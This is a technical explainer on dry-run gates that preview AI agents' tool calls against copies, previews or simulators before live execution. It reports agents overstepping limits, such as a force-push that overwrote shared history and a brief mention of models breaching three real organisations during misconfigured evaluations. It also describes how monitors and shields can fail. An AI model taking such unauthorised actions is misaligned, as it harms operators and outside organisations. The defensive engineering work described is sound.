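# Using no-load virtual execution to check AI-generated task requests before they reach live systems

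## What a no-load run is and where it stands between request and live system

A no-load run is a trial in which an instruction executes but cannot change the real system. Most engineers would call it a dry run. Other names for roughly the same practice include simulated execution, preview, pre-execution check and, rarely, "no-load virtual execution".

No-load runs, or dry runs, are older than AI agents, the programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Dry-Run*, a tutorial on agent design, traces the practice to the command-line tools rsync, which copies files between machines and has a dry-run option, and Terraform, whose plan command lists the changes a configuration would make to a company's servers. The phrase "dry run" seems to come from American fire departments, whose crews practised call-outs without pumping water. The check serves a new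 purpose with agents, because a language model now writes commands that a person used to type, and often nobody reads them before they take effect.

### How a language model acts on business software

A language model by itself only produces output. To let it cancel an order or restart a server, developers connect it to ordinary software by giving it a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. When a user's message calls for a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The application around the model runs the corresponding database query, web call or file write and returns the output to the model, which may then write another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the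 model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for OpenAI's models, and one of its example tools issues refunds for lost orders.

A task request is a machine-readable instruction, such as an API call (a message to another program's interface), a database query or a shell command. A live resource is a database, service, device or account that the request can read or change. A side effect is any change the request leaves behind, apart from the answer it returns.

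Because the application executes the request, not the model, other software can intercept the request first. On its blog, SIGPLAN (2025), the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes control software that checks whether the requested tool is on a list of allowed tools before making the call, and says that every commercial system using AI models requires some version of this software. The gate is the component between the request and its execution that either forwards the request or stops it. A list of allowed tools is about the simplest check a gate can apply. It would not help in the following hypothetical case, whose figures are also invented.

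An online shop recorded 48 orders twice last week. A member of staff tells the shop's AI assistant to cancel the duplicates. The assistant picks the right tool but leaves out the condition that limits the request to duplicates, so the request selects all 4,812 orders from last week, including 4,764 that customers are waiting for. The order service accepts the request because it is valid and the assistant has permission to cancel orders. For each cancelled order, the service also refunds the customer and emails a notice. A misoperation is an action like this one, which the system accepts and executes although the person responsible did not intend it.

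### How requests go wrong

Sometimes the model picks the wrong tool. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) separates confusion between similar tools, such as send_sms in place of send_email, from a failure to understand the request, as when a user wants an account deleted and the model selects create_user. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), Grok-4 had a wrong-tool rate of 24.07% against 8.02% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking, though Gemini's refusal rate was 24.56%. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures are dated. The paper's broader finding that the main difficulty has moved from the form of a request to its meaning will probably last longer.

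The arguments in a request can also be wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, lists wrong argument names, types and values among the errors. Software can catch a wrong name or type because it breaks the schema, but a wrong value of the right type still fits the schema. The review also reports that models tend to invent a plausible value when the user has left out a required one, instead of asking for it. An invented customer number is harmless unless it belongs to a real customer.

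A request that looks sound can also act on the wrong target. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collects failures from agents working on websites, operating systems and databases. In one, a page loaded slowly, and the agent acted on the wrong person's profile as if it had reached the right one. In another, an agent told to change file permissions "except those of mine" changed them everywhere. The cancellation request fails in much the same way, by covering far more than the user meant.

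Often the problem is that the agent is mistaken about the state of the system. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that kept writing queries for an old database layout after someone had renamed the columns. Some of the queries failed, and others could return wrong results without any error. *StateWise* (2026) describes a coding agent whose stored record listed a branch as unprotected. The branch was protected, and the agent force-pushed to it, overwriting the shared history. Such mismatches can occur without a bug. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that copies of a database lag behind the original, other people change the same record, and a response can time out after the write has gone through.

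Any of these errors is more likely to do lasting harm if it goes unnoticed. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes a clean failure, where the system refuses the action and the agent can try again, from a silent failure, where the action takes effect in the wrong place and nothing signals it. A command with an unsupported option usually produces an error message. But if a file has shifted by one line, an edit meant for lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift silently corrupted 99.1% of files edited by line number. Cancelling the 4,812 orders would be a larger silent failure. The order service would return a success code, and the shop would learn of the mistake from its customers.

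### The five steps of the check

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, describes the general idea as a proxy between the agent and the real environment. The agent can use the proxy to learn what a command or tool call would return before running it in the real environment.

1. Capture the request. The gate intercepts it after the model has written it and before anything executes.
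2. Run it against a stand-in. A stand-in is whatever answers in place of the live resource: a preview mode, a copy, a stub (a piece of code that returns a prepared answer) or a simulator.
3. Read the result. The gate looks for exception markers, signs that execution broke off abnormally, such as an error code or a stack trace; for failure returns, orderly answers saying that the request was not carried out; and for a timeout, the absence of an answer within a set time, which by itself indicates neither success nor failure. Some stand-ins also supply an effect summary, a list of what the request would create, change or delete.
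4. Decide. The gate passes the request, stops it, sends it back to the model for correction or refers it to a person.
5. Make the live call. Only a request that has passed reaches the live resource.

In the shop example, a run against a copy of the order database would finish without an exception marker, a failure return or a timeout, and its effect summary would list 4,812 cancellations. A gate that checks only for signs of error would forward this faulty request, which is called a false pass. A gate that also compares the count with the 48 in the instruction would stop it. Stopping a sound request is called a false block.

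The usefulness of a no-load run depends on how well the stand-in matches what it replaces. *Dry-Run* warns that the check becomes meaningless if the estimated number of affected items is wildly off, say 5 when the true number is 5,000. The survey adds that a confidently wrong proxy can be worse than none.

### Neighbouring checks

Static validation examines the text of a request without running anything, and it can catch many errors. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a nonexistent tool, a missing or undeclared argument and a value of the wrong type can all be detected from the list of tools alone, without knowing the system's current state. Althoubi built a static verifier for shell commands and tested it on 9,930 commands covering 482 programs. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically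 taking 2.55 milliseconds per command. Two of its checks, for syntax and for the existence of the program, found half of the errors with no false alarms. Because validation is this fast, there is little reason not to do it first and reserve the no-load run for requests that pass.

The harder errors still get through, though. Althoubi states explicitly that the verifier does not judge whether the intended change is correct. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second language model that checks arguments against each tool's description and flags those that make no sense, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects a stock-market ticker. Its validator found every syntactic error but only 63 to 71% of the semantic ones, depending on the model used. The shop's request might well pass both kinds of validation, because the number 4,812 appears nowhere in its text and emerges only when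 the request is run against the data. Static inspection can also make a call that does nothing look harmful. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a study of harmful tool calls, gives the example of a seemingly substantive call that filters job candidates by a field that no record contains. To find out what the recorded calls would have done, the researchers had to run them against a representative state and see what changed.

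Testing before deployment uses some of the same techniques for a different purpose. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, built a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments and gave them 300 tasks. For the tasks that change records, they loaded fresh databases with known contents, let the agents work, and compared snapshots from before and after. The technique is close to a no-load run, but no live request depends on the outcome, because the tests evaluate the agents. An agent that did well last month may still write a faulty cancellation request this morning, and its test score can't be used to identify that request in advance.

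Many systems instead ask a person to approve each risky request without running it. The approver in the shop would see a request to cancel orders with two dates in it, which looks much like what the colleague asked for. Approvers may also get many requests. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, applied an approval policy to 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack and counted 1,904 points at which it would have required a person's approval, about 1.6 per run. Althoubi doubts that anyone can audit every action of a fast agent. The approver is still needed after a no-load run, but the run can give them an effect summary, and "4,812 orders" is much easier to judge than a date range.

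The remaining alternative is to let the request through and undo the damage afterward. Waghmare and Sufi name three conditions for exact restoration: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Even when a backup exists, restoring it can do new damage. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out edits that others had made since the copy was saved, and deleting a table to reverse its creation also deleted a row that someone had added to it. Repair also can't start until somebody notices the damage, which may take a while after a silent failure.

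### Read-only, reversible and irreversible requests

A read-only request, such as looking up an order's status, changes nothing, so a trial run would mostly repeat the work. The difficulty is being sure that a request is read-only. Waghmare and Sufi caution that a database query beginning with SELECT, the standard keyword for reading data, may still call functions that write. A reversible request makes a change that the operator can undo with reasonable effort or expense. An irreversible request makes a change that nobody can undo, or that would take effort or expense out of proportion to the task to undo.

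Waghmare and Sufi use a finer scale, from R0 (read-only) to R4 (most severe), and apply it to 536 tools on 20 servers that connect language models to other software. They rate 62.1% of the tools R0 and 21.5% R4. The R4 tools make up 115 of the 203 that can change anything. These are draft labels, and the classifier also assigns R4 by default to calls it does not recognise. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft in 75 cases and were higher in 67, so the draft may be too lenient, though the review was not independent.

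Disclosure is the effect that people and models most easily misjudge. Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery of content to outsiders at R4, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. In the demonstration that accompanies *Dry-Run*, Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, predicted the effects of three actions and scored their irreversibility from 1 to 5. It gave 5 to deleting user records, 2 to adding a line to a notes file, and 1 to emailing 50 customers. An operator who carefully checked only the actions that the model scored as irreversible would have let the email go out without that check.

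The cancellation request combines all of these effects. Staff could set the orders' status back to "open" in an afternoon. Recovering 4,764 refunds would be slow and would depend on the customers' cooperation, and the emails cannot be recalled. Waghmare and Sufi classify such mixed requests by their most severe effect, so the whole request counts as irreversible.

A no-load run can save the operator from having to undo a reversible request, but it matters most for irreversible ones, where an error that reaches the live system can't be repaired. Unfortunately, these requests also tend to be the hardest to try out, since a payment or an email takes effect outside the system the operator can copy.

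## Running the real code with its effects withheld

A stand-in is most likely to match the live resource when it is the same program. An operator can stop that program just before it makes its change, or let it make the change somewhere that can be discarded afterwards. The system's own code then produces the answer, so nobody has to predict it. How far to trust that answer depends on how much of the code runs.

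### Preview modes built into the service

Many services accept a parameter that turns a request into a preview. On Amazon EC2, which rents out virtual servers, a call with the DryRun parameter checks authorization without carrying out the operation, according to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation page *IAM policies for Amazon EC2*. An agent can therefore check whether it has permission to terminate a particular server without terminating it. If it does, EC2 returns the code DryRunOperation. The check doesn't test whether the user meant that server. Its result may also be out of date, because policy changes can take several minutes to take effect. AWS recommends waiting five minutes before testing them.

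Kinesis, Amazon's data-streaming service, gained a parameter with the same name on 1 September 2026. AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run* explains that this version also checks the request's parameters and confirms that the target exists. A gate that gave every passed DryRun the same weight would therefore overrate a pass from EC2. Before September, according to AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026), customers often tested their permissions with a request built to fail, such as a record larger than the service accepts. That was a poor substitute for a preview, because if Amazon had raised the size limit, the test record could have been written to the live stream.

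Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications on a cluster of machines, previews far more of a request. Every change to the cluster goes through one program, the API server. Users at first had a preview that ran on their own computers and, as Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) describes it, only printed the object they were about to send. A user's computer can't easily work out what the server will make of that object. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) gives the example of merged lists, whose final order was hard to know in advance. The developers therefore built a preview into the server itself. According to the Kubernetes reference documentation, the server handles a request marked dryRun=All in roughly these steps:

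1. It checks that the sender has permission to make the real change.
2. It merges a partial update into the existing object and fills in default values.
3. It runs the admission controllers, which are plug-ins that can alter or refuse a request, for instance to enforce a quota, and validates the result.
4. It skips the write to storage and returns the object that it would have stored, with the usual status code.

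Because these steps use the cluster's current state, the preview can reveal conflicts that a permission check would miss. Trying to create an object that already exists returns an AlreadyExists error, and updating a missing one returns NotFound.

A dry run leaves out everything that the write to storage would trigger. According to the documentation of Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, no controllers act on the object, no Pods (the running units of an application) start, and no external system receives a call. A deployment that names a missing program image can therefore pass. In a real deletion, other programs may start cleaning up as soon as the server has marked the object for removal. A dry run never stores that mark, so it also can't show whether one of those programs would erase a disk.

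Previewing also causes problems when one request depends on another. Suppose an agent previews the creation of a namespace, a named section of the cluster, and then previews a service inside it. The second preview fails because the namespace was never created. The server will probably also generate different names, identifiers and network addresses in the real run, so if an agent copies an identifier from a preview into its next request, that request will refer to something that does not exist.

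A setting that the model has invented can also pass the preview. By default, the API server drops any field it does not recognise and attaches a warning to an otherwise successful response. If a model writes a plausible but nonexistent field for a memory limit, the preview and the live call both succeed, and the application runs without the limit. Strict validation rejects such a request. Kubernetes' command-line tool, kubectl, uses it by default, but a program that calls the API directly has to ask for it. The forced deletion of a corrupt object, an experimental feature that can break the cluster, cannot be previewed at all, because the sender must leave the dry-run parameter unset.

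Terraform's plan command comes closer to producing a finished effect summary. According to *terraform plan command*, by Terraform's developer HashiCorp, it reads the current state of the remote objects, compares it with the configuration and proposes the changes that would make them match. The remote services do little more than answer those reads. Terraform reaches each service through a provider, a plug-in with one function for planning a change and another for applying it. The planning function predicts the "approximate effect" of the real run, according to Terraform's design documentation. A rule that only the remote service enforces, such as a limit on the number of servers, may not be checked until the real call.

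Terraform checks providers' predictions against the real run. A provider must mark any value it cannot predict as unknown, and every value it does predict must match the real result. During the apply step, Terraform calls the planning function again with the missing values filled in. It stops if the new plan contradicts the old one, for example by deleting and re-creating an object that was supposed to be updated in place. It also compares the finished object with the plan and, as HashiCorp notes, raises an error if they differ, though by then the remote object has already changed. Providers built on Terraform's original development kit are exempt from some of these errors for historical reasons, so a deviation may show up only later, as a failure elsewhere.

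A plan also depends on what Terraform could read. Providers detect changes made outside Terraform on a best-effort basis, and none can read back a value that the remote service only lets them write. An operator can skip the reading to save time with `-refresh=false`, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

Ansible, which applies a list of tasks (a playbook) to servers, has a check mode whose coverage varies from task to task. Each task uses a module, and Ansible's *Validating tasks* explains that modules that support check mode report the changes they would have made, while the others "report nothing and do nothing". A gate could easily treat that silence as a clean result. Tasks whose conditions depend on the results of earlier tasks also produce no output. The documentation of Ansible's command module adds that an arbitrary command cannot be subject to check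 mode, though a few options can predict whether it would run, so check mode would be of little use for an agent that works mostly through shell commands. Check mode may also miss errors in modules that support it. *Check mode and diff*, from the cloud provider IONOS, warns that the real API calls may fail after check mode has passed.

In PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, the developer of each command must implement its preview by placing each change behind a call to a function named ShouldProcess. In a normal run, the function returns true and the change goes ahead. With the -WhatIf option, it prints a description of the change and returns false, so the command skips the change and continues. Marquette's *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* shows a wildcard deletion with -WhatIf that lists three files, one of them named importantfile.txt, and deletes none. Marquette puts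 the ShouldProcess call as close to the change as possible, so that the setup and validation code still runs and the user sees its errors. In a loop, he calls the function once per item, which is why the preview lists every file.

### Why a shared code path stays faithful longer

Marquette's placement also makes the preview easier to maintain. In the online shop from the earlier example, the cancellation code might look up the orders, check that the shop can still cancel each one, calculate the refunds, and then write the new status, pay the money back and send the emails. A guard before the writing step turns the earlier steps into a preview. If the shop later decides that nobody may cancel a shipped order, a developer adds the rule to the cancellation code and the preview applies it too. With a separate preview function, the developer would have to add the rule in both places. If they forgot,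 the preview would still approve cancellations that the live service refuses. It would be worse if someone extended the live cancellation to orders from partner shops without updating the separate preview, because the preview would then give too small a count.

Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, a guide to designing command-line tools for agents, makes this argument more generally and concludes that "two divergent code paths will drift". In its rsync example, a dry run in some versions may compare file checksums differently from a real transfer, and so report files as identical that the real run would copy. The guide gives examples but doesn't measure how often previews drift, though the mechanism is familiar enough from ordinary software maintenance to be convincing.

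Another of its rsync examples has a different cause. A dry run may list a file as ready to copy even though the real run will fail because it lacks write permission, which rsync checks only when it writes. Sharing code would not help here, since the check sits behind the guard and never runs in a preview. The tool's author has to run the check earlier, for instance by testing for write permission during planning. Some checks can't be moved this way. For example, a database that rejects duplicate invoice numbers can enforce the rule reliably only when somebody inserts the invoice.

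The guide also recommends an automated test that performs a dry run on known data, then the real operation on the same data, and compares the two. If developers repeat this test after every code change, it will catch drift whether or not the preview has its own code path. The guide would also have each tool declare how deep its preview goes, with "syntax" for checks that need no contact with the live system and "state" for checks that read it. A separate field, "unsimulated", would list effects that the tool cannot preview, and a gate could then refer any request with such an effect to a person.

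Some agent software places the guard much earlier. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a mode that runs the operator's policy rules on a tool call and then returns a placeholder with the tool's name and arguments. It skips the tool's execute function, which contains everything specific to the tool. None of the order service's code would run, so the figure of 4,812 cancellations would never appear. This mode is useful for testing policy rules but much less useful for finding out what a request does.

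### Executing the request and discarding the result

Where a service has no preview, or its guard hides too much, an operator can let the request finish and then discard what it did. Databases have long supported this through transactions. A transaction is a group of statements whose changes become permanent together when the sender commits them, or disappear when the sender rolls them back. Suppose the shop's assistant could write SQL, the standard database language, directly to a PostgreSQL order database. A no-load run of its faulty request might look like this:

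```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '1s';
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '5s';

UPDATE orders
SET    status = 'cancelled'
WHERE  order_date >= '2026-09-28'
AND    order_date <  '2026-10-05';
-- the database replies: UPDATE 4812

ROLLBACK;
```

BEGIN opens the transaction, and the next two lines limit how long a statement may wait for a lock and how long it may run. The database then actually changes 4,812 rows, but other users still see the old statuses. The database returns the row count, which the gate can compare with the 48 duplicates in the instruction. ROLLBACK then cancels the changes. If the gate adds RETURNING order_id to the update, it also gets a list of the affected orders.

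This tests more than most previews. The database checks the new values against its constraints and runs any triggers, pieces of code that respond automatically to a change. But if the designer has deferred a constraint until the commit, a run that ends in a rollback never reaches that check, so the gate has to force it with SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE before rolling back.

A rollback does not restore everything. In PostgreSQL, it does not return numbers issued from a sequence, the counter behind automatic numbering. If a trigger creates a numbered credit note for every cancellation, the trial uses up 4,812 numbers, and the shop's accountant may ask about the gap. The abandoned row versions also take up space until the database cleans them up.

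While the transaction is open, the database holds a lock on every row the update touches, so a colleague who tries to correct the delivery address on one of the 4,812 orders has to wait for the rollback. The time limits in the example apply to individual statements, so they don't limit the pause between the update and the rollback. The gate should therefore roll back as soon as it has the count, before any model or person considers the result.

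Messages are the most serious exception. If a trigger calls an outside program that emails the customer, a rollback can't unsend the email. In the shop, the refunds and emails come from the order service, which runs outside the database. A trial of the SQL alone would show the cancellations but not the refunds. A trial of the whole service inside a database transaction would be worse, because the rollback would restore the orders after the payment company had paid the refunds.

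A rollback also works only if the request stays inside the transaction, and SQL written by a language model may not. If the SQL contains a COMMIT, the changes before it become permanent and the gate's ROLLBACK can't undo them. In MySQL, a statement that alters a table's structure automatically commits the open transaction, whereas PostgreSQL can roll back most structural changes. A gate that relies on rollback should refuse requests that contain transaction commands, and its designers need to know which statements cause an automatic commit in their database.

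A separate copy of the database avoids the locks and lets an agent try several dependent requests in a row. Fully cloning a large database takes considerable time and storage. A database branch takes less of both because it initially shares the original's stored data and saves only later changes (copy-on-write). On a branch, the assistant could cancel the orders, recalculate the stock and run the weekly sales report, and the gate could inspect the combined outcome. However, the branch lacks orders that arrive after the operator creates it. It also contains the shop's real customer data, so it needs the same protection as the original.

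Copy-on-write file systems do much the same for shell commands. The command reads the real files from a read-only lower layer, and all its writes go into an initially empty upper layer. If the command deletes a file, the file system puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original. The operator can then inspect the upper layer to see everything the command created, changed or deleted, and discard it. This would be a practical way to preview the arbitrary commands that Ansible's check mode can't cover. The overlay protects only the directories under it, so writes to a network drive outside it take effect as usual.

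A container adds isolation by giving the running program its own view of files, processes and network connections, and the operator can delete the container after the trial. It does not by itself cut the program off from the outside world. Docker, the best-known container software, lets a program connect to the internet by default, and anything the program writes to a shared host directory remains after the container is deleted.

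Developers can also build a shadow copy of the state that matters for a particular decision. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that help military staff plan medical evacuations and supplies. A gate called a shield applies each tool call to a shadow copy of the mission's state before the call has any real effect, then checks rules about place, time and the meaning of text. It commits the call only if the combined verdict allows it. In one example, an agent makes four calls that each look admissible. It obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a lawful route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest, and sends the aircraft across. Only the free text of the manifest mentions ammunition. The shield refuses the crossing because the shadow state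 records the earlier steps, whereas a gate that examined only the last call would have allowed it.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the shield in simulated missions. A planning agent without knowledge of the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the shield and in none with it. About four in five of the refused runs still reached a permitted outcome. The check took only microseconds per event, but it used a compact model of a mission, and copying a company's database takes far longer. The researchers also report that the assurance fails when the monitored set of tools is incomplete or when somebody can forge the evidence.

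### Whether the run is really without load

All these methods can leak side effects. Kubernetes has the most explicit safeguard because its developers had to handle code they did not control. An admission webhook is an admission controller that runs outside the API server, which sends it each relevant request over the network and waits for a decision. A webhook might record every request in an inventory or notify a colleague, and it would do so during a dry run too, unless its author prevented it.

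Kubernetes therefore requires a webhook's owner to declare its side effects in a field named sideEffects. The owner sets the field to None if the webhook has no side effects, or to NoneOnDryRun if it suppresses them whenever the server marks a request as a dry run. If a preview would trigger a webhook that has not declared either value, the server fails the request, which may block a harmless one. The server does not verify the declaration, so a webhook whose owner has wrongly set the field to None will still write during previews. Kubernetes' built-in controllers can have side effects too. The quota controller, for example, deducts a request from the available quota while checking it, so the developers had to make it recognise dry runs.

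The switch that withholds effects sometimes fails. In Kubernetes, a request that includes the `dryRun` parameter without the value `All` runs with its side effects. In Ansible, a task marked `check_mode: false` makes real changes even when the operator runs the playbook in check mode. When a language model writes the playbook, the gate has to search for that line before the trial begins. Ansible's diff mode prints before-and-after comparisons, but it does not prevent changes unless the operator combines it with check mode.

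A PowerShell command normally passes its -WhatIf setting on to the commands it calls, but the setting is lost when a function in one script module calls a function in another. Two modules that pass their own tests can therefore make real changes during a preview when used together. Marquette considers this very dangerous and recommends passing the setting explicitly in every call.

The damage a leak can do depends on the credentials available to the trial. Kubernetes requires the same authorization for a dry run as for the real request, so anyone who can preview a deletion can also carry it out by leaving off one parameter. The gate should therefore hold the credential and add the dry-run parameter itself, and the agent should have no direct access to the API server. A clone of the shop's order system may also include live credentials, such as the key to its payment company account, along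 with 4,764 real email addresses. If the operator starts the clone without replacing these, a trial cancellation will pay real refunds and email real customers. Some payment companies offer test accounts that accept the same calls without moving money. Without a test account, the trial needs a stub or simulator in place of the payment company.

An operator should test a trial environment's isolation rather than rely on its design. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A simple test is to try, from inside the environment, to connect to a live address and to log in to a live service with the environment's stored credentials. Both attempts should fail. The operator should repeat the test whenever the network settings or credentials change. The operator can also compare the live resource before and after a trial,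 although other people's changes will complicate the comparison.

A trial that changes nothing can still put some load on the live system. Terraform locks its record of the infrastructure while it makes a plan, so colleagues working with the same record may have to wait. Previews that read live data can run into the service's rate limits. Dry-run calls to Amazon's service for managing encryption keys cost money and count towards its request quota, according to AWS's *Testing your permissions*. A gate that previewed every call before making it would use up that quota about twice as fast.

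## Simulating the system's answer

An operator can't always run the real code. The shop in the earlier example has no copy of its payment company's software, and a chemical company doesn't keep a second plant for testing commands. A no-load run is still possible if a substitute for the live resource produces a likely answer. The substitute could be a stub, an engineers' model of the plant, or a language model that simulates the tool. The answers are only predictions, because none of these substitutes runs the real system.

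### Stubs and hand-written mock services

A fixed stub gives the same kind of reply whatever it receives. A stub for the shop's refund service might always return "refund accepted" and a made-up reference number. This lets the trial of a multi-step task continue, since the assistant's next request may need a reference number. But the reply gives no information about the refund itself, because the stub would accept 4,764 refunds instead of one, or a refund larger than the original payment.

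A mock service keeps records and uses them to answer requests. If the assistant cancels an order and then looks it up, the mock returns the order as cancelled. Zhang and colleagues mention two test suites with tools of this kind, ToolSandbox and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They consider such tools precise within the cases their developers planned for but hard to extend, since a person has to write each one. Developers have therefore used them mainly to evaluate agents. A shop that depends on three outside services could probably write and maintain three mocks, but doing the same for an agent with access to hundreds of tools would take too much work.

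StableToolBench, another test suite, builds its simulated tools from real responses, which someone first has to collect. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also answers invalid calls that a real server would reject. That would be a serious fault in a gate, because those invalid calls would pass.

### Language models that play the tool

In 2023 Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools and so needs neither hand-written tools nor recorded responses. Lin and Milani Fard (2025) describe how it works in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*. The model receives the tool's description and the agent's call, and writes the output that the tool would plausibly produce. The agent carries on as if the output were real, producing a complete sequence of actions with no real effects. Another language model then rates the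 sequence for risk. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, agents failed more than 20% of the time.

ToolEmu's emulator can draw only on its training data, its prompt and the tool descriptions. Lin and Milani Fard give the example of a user who asks an agent to find the five processes that use the most computing power and terminate them. The emulator has no data from the user's computer, so it generates five fictional processes with random identification numbers. The agent then "terminates" these processes, and the evaluator judges a sequence that could never happen on that machine. If one of the five real processes were the user's database, the trial would not show it.

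The proposed solution is to run the opening read-only actions for real. A language model classifies each action. As long as the actions only read, the user's computer executes them, and the emulator receives the results as its starting state. The emulator takes over at the first action that might change something. It also answers any later reads, because a real read after a simulated write would return the old state. In the example, the list of processes would be real and only the termination would be simulated.

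Lin and Milani Fard assume that reading is safe but concede that it may not be, since a read can expose passwords or help an attacker prepare. The design also depends on correct classification. If the classifier labels a write as a read, the trial makes a real change, using the administrator rights the design gives the agent.

The experiments don't test the claim in the paper's abstract that real reads improve the evaluator's risk descriptions. They used R-Judge, a set of 162 recorded agent cases, and the part of the software that wrote and used the risk descriptions could not yet take in results from a real machine. Lin and Milani Fard instead measured how much a written description of the risk helps the evaluator. GPT-3.5 judged 54.9% of the cases correctly without a description, 73.5% with one written by GPT-4, and 75.3% with the one supplied by R-Judge. These models are now old, but the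 benefit of telling an evaluator what to look for may well carry over to newer ones. Lin and Milani Fard leave the effect of the starting state to future work.

### How Gecko works

Gecko, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also uses a language model to simulate the tool, but adds stricter checks on the input and a judgement of the output. One of the paper's examples is a request to create a folder named "temp" inside a folder named "document".

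Each simulated call first passes through the argument validator described earlier, which combines fixed rules with a helper model. To test it, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write calls for one part of BFCL, and people sorted the faulty ones into syntactic and semantic errors. The validator caught between 63% (with Qwen-2.5-7B as the helper) and 71% (with GPT-4o) of the semantic errors, and it never rejected a correct argument. These results are consistent with the helper's instructions to accept an argument whenever it is uncertain. An operator more concerned about false passes than false blocks could reverse that instruction.

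If the call is valid, a response generator writes the tool's reply. It receives the call, the schema and a record of what earlier calls did, and its reply must follow the schema exactly. Two of its instructions limit what a gate could detect from the reply. When the agent looks up something that the record doesn't contain, the generator must invent realistic data instead of answering "not found". When the agent creates, changes or deletes something, the generator must report success unless that would contradict an earlier reply.

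These instructions suit a simulator meant to help an agent practise, but in a gate they would remove most of the failure returns the gate is supposed to read. Suppose the shop's real order service refuses to cancel orders that have already shipped. If neither the tool description nor the record mentions this rule, Gecko would report a successful cancellation. It would also confirm a change to a customer number the agent made up.

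The record, which Zhang and colleagues call the task state, is a short text that a helper model updates after every call. If the state contains "apples in cart: 3" and a call removes one apple, the helper model changes the 3 to 2. The first version comes from the task description and the tool schemas, so any detail missing from both is a guess.

A judge model decides whether the simulated calls did what the user asked. It turns the task into a checklist, usually of four to eight items, then marks each item using the task state, the calls and the replies. In the folder example, the agent's first attempt creates temp beside document. Every call succeeds, but the estimated state shows the folder in the wrong place, so the judge marks the attempt as failed and reports what is missing. For any task that cancels, deletes or refunds something, the checklist must include an item requiring that the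 changes "affected only the user-requested scope, and nothing else". The shop's faulty request violates this item. The judge could notice the violation only if the estimated state showed the thousands of extra orders, and a simulator without access to the order database has no information about them.

After a failure, the agent's model receives the failed attempt and the judge's comments, then tries again. Each retry runs in its own session and starts from the same snapshot of the task state, so a folder that the first attempt put in the wrong place is gone when the second begins.

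### Why GATS is an aid and not a gate

Zhang and colleagues' refinement method, GATS (Grounding Agent Test-time Scaling), is built on Gecko. In their tests on BFCL, it allows up to three retries. If the judge accepts an attempt, GATS places that plan before the user's original message, and the agent then does the task with the real tools. The agent is instructed to check simulated values with its own calls, since an order number from the simulation may not exist in the real system.

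If the judge accepts none of the attempts, the agent still calls the real tools, without a plan. A gate would stop there or call a person. Even after a successful simulation, GATS doesn't hold the agent to the plan, so the live request may differ from the one the judge accepted. An operator could build a gate from Gecko's parts by blocking the task once the retries run out and forwarding only the calls that passed. The published results don't show how such a gate would perform.

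### What the tests measured

The main test used BFCLv3, the third version of the leaderboard, with 3,633 tasks and 8,578 tools. In single-round tasks, an answer is correct only if its tool calls exactly match the reference solution. These include tasks where no tool fits and the model should make no call. In multi-round tasks, the benchmark checks after each round whether the outcome, such as the contents of a file, is correct. A mistake in any round fails the whole task. The overall score averages the results for expert-written single-round tasks, single-round tasks from real use, and multi-round tasks.

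With GATS, the overall scores of all nine models rose by between 2.5 and 8.7 points, although Gemini 3.0 Pro got slightly worse on one type of task. GPT-4o rose from 76.93% to 84.62%, and GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, rose from 75.63% to 81.11%. GPT-4o's largest gain, from 78.45% to 93.42%, was on real-use tasks where the right answer was to make no call. Its score on multi-round tasks rose from 61% to 72%.

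BFCLv3 measures how often a model calls tools correctly, but it doesn't weight errors by the harm they would do, so a wrong weather query lowers the score as much as a wrong deletion. The gains therefore show that simulated practice makes requests more accurate. That should reduce misoperations, but the gains don't show by how much. Zhang and colleagues examined 47 tasks that succeeded only with GATS. The faults it had most often corrected were incomplete plans in the multi-round tasks and missing or unnecessary calls in the single-round ones. It had also corrected wrong arguments in 19 of the 47.

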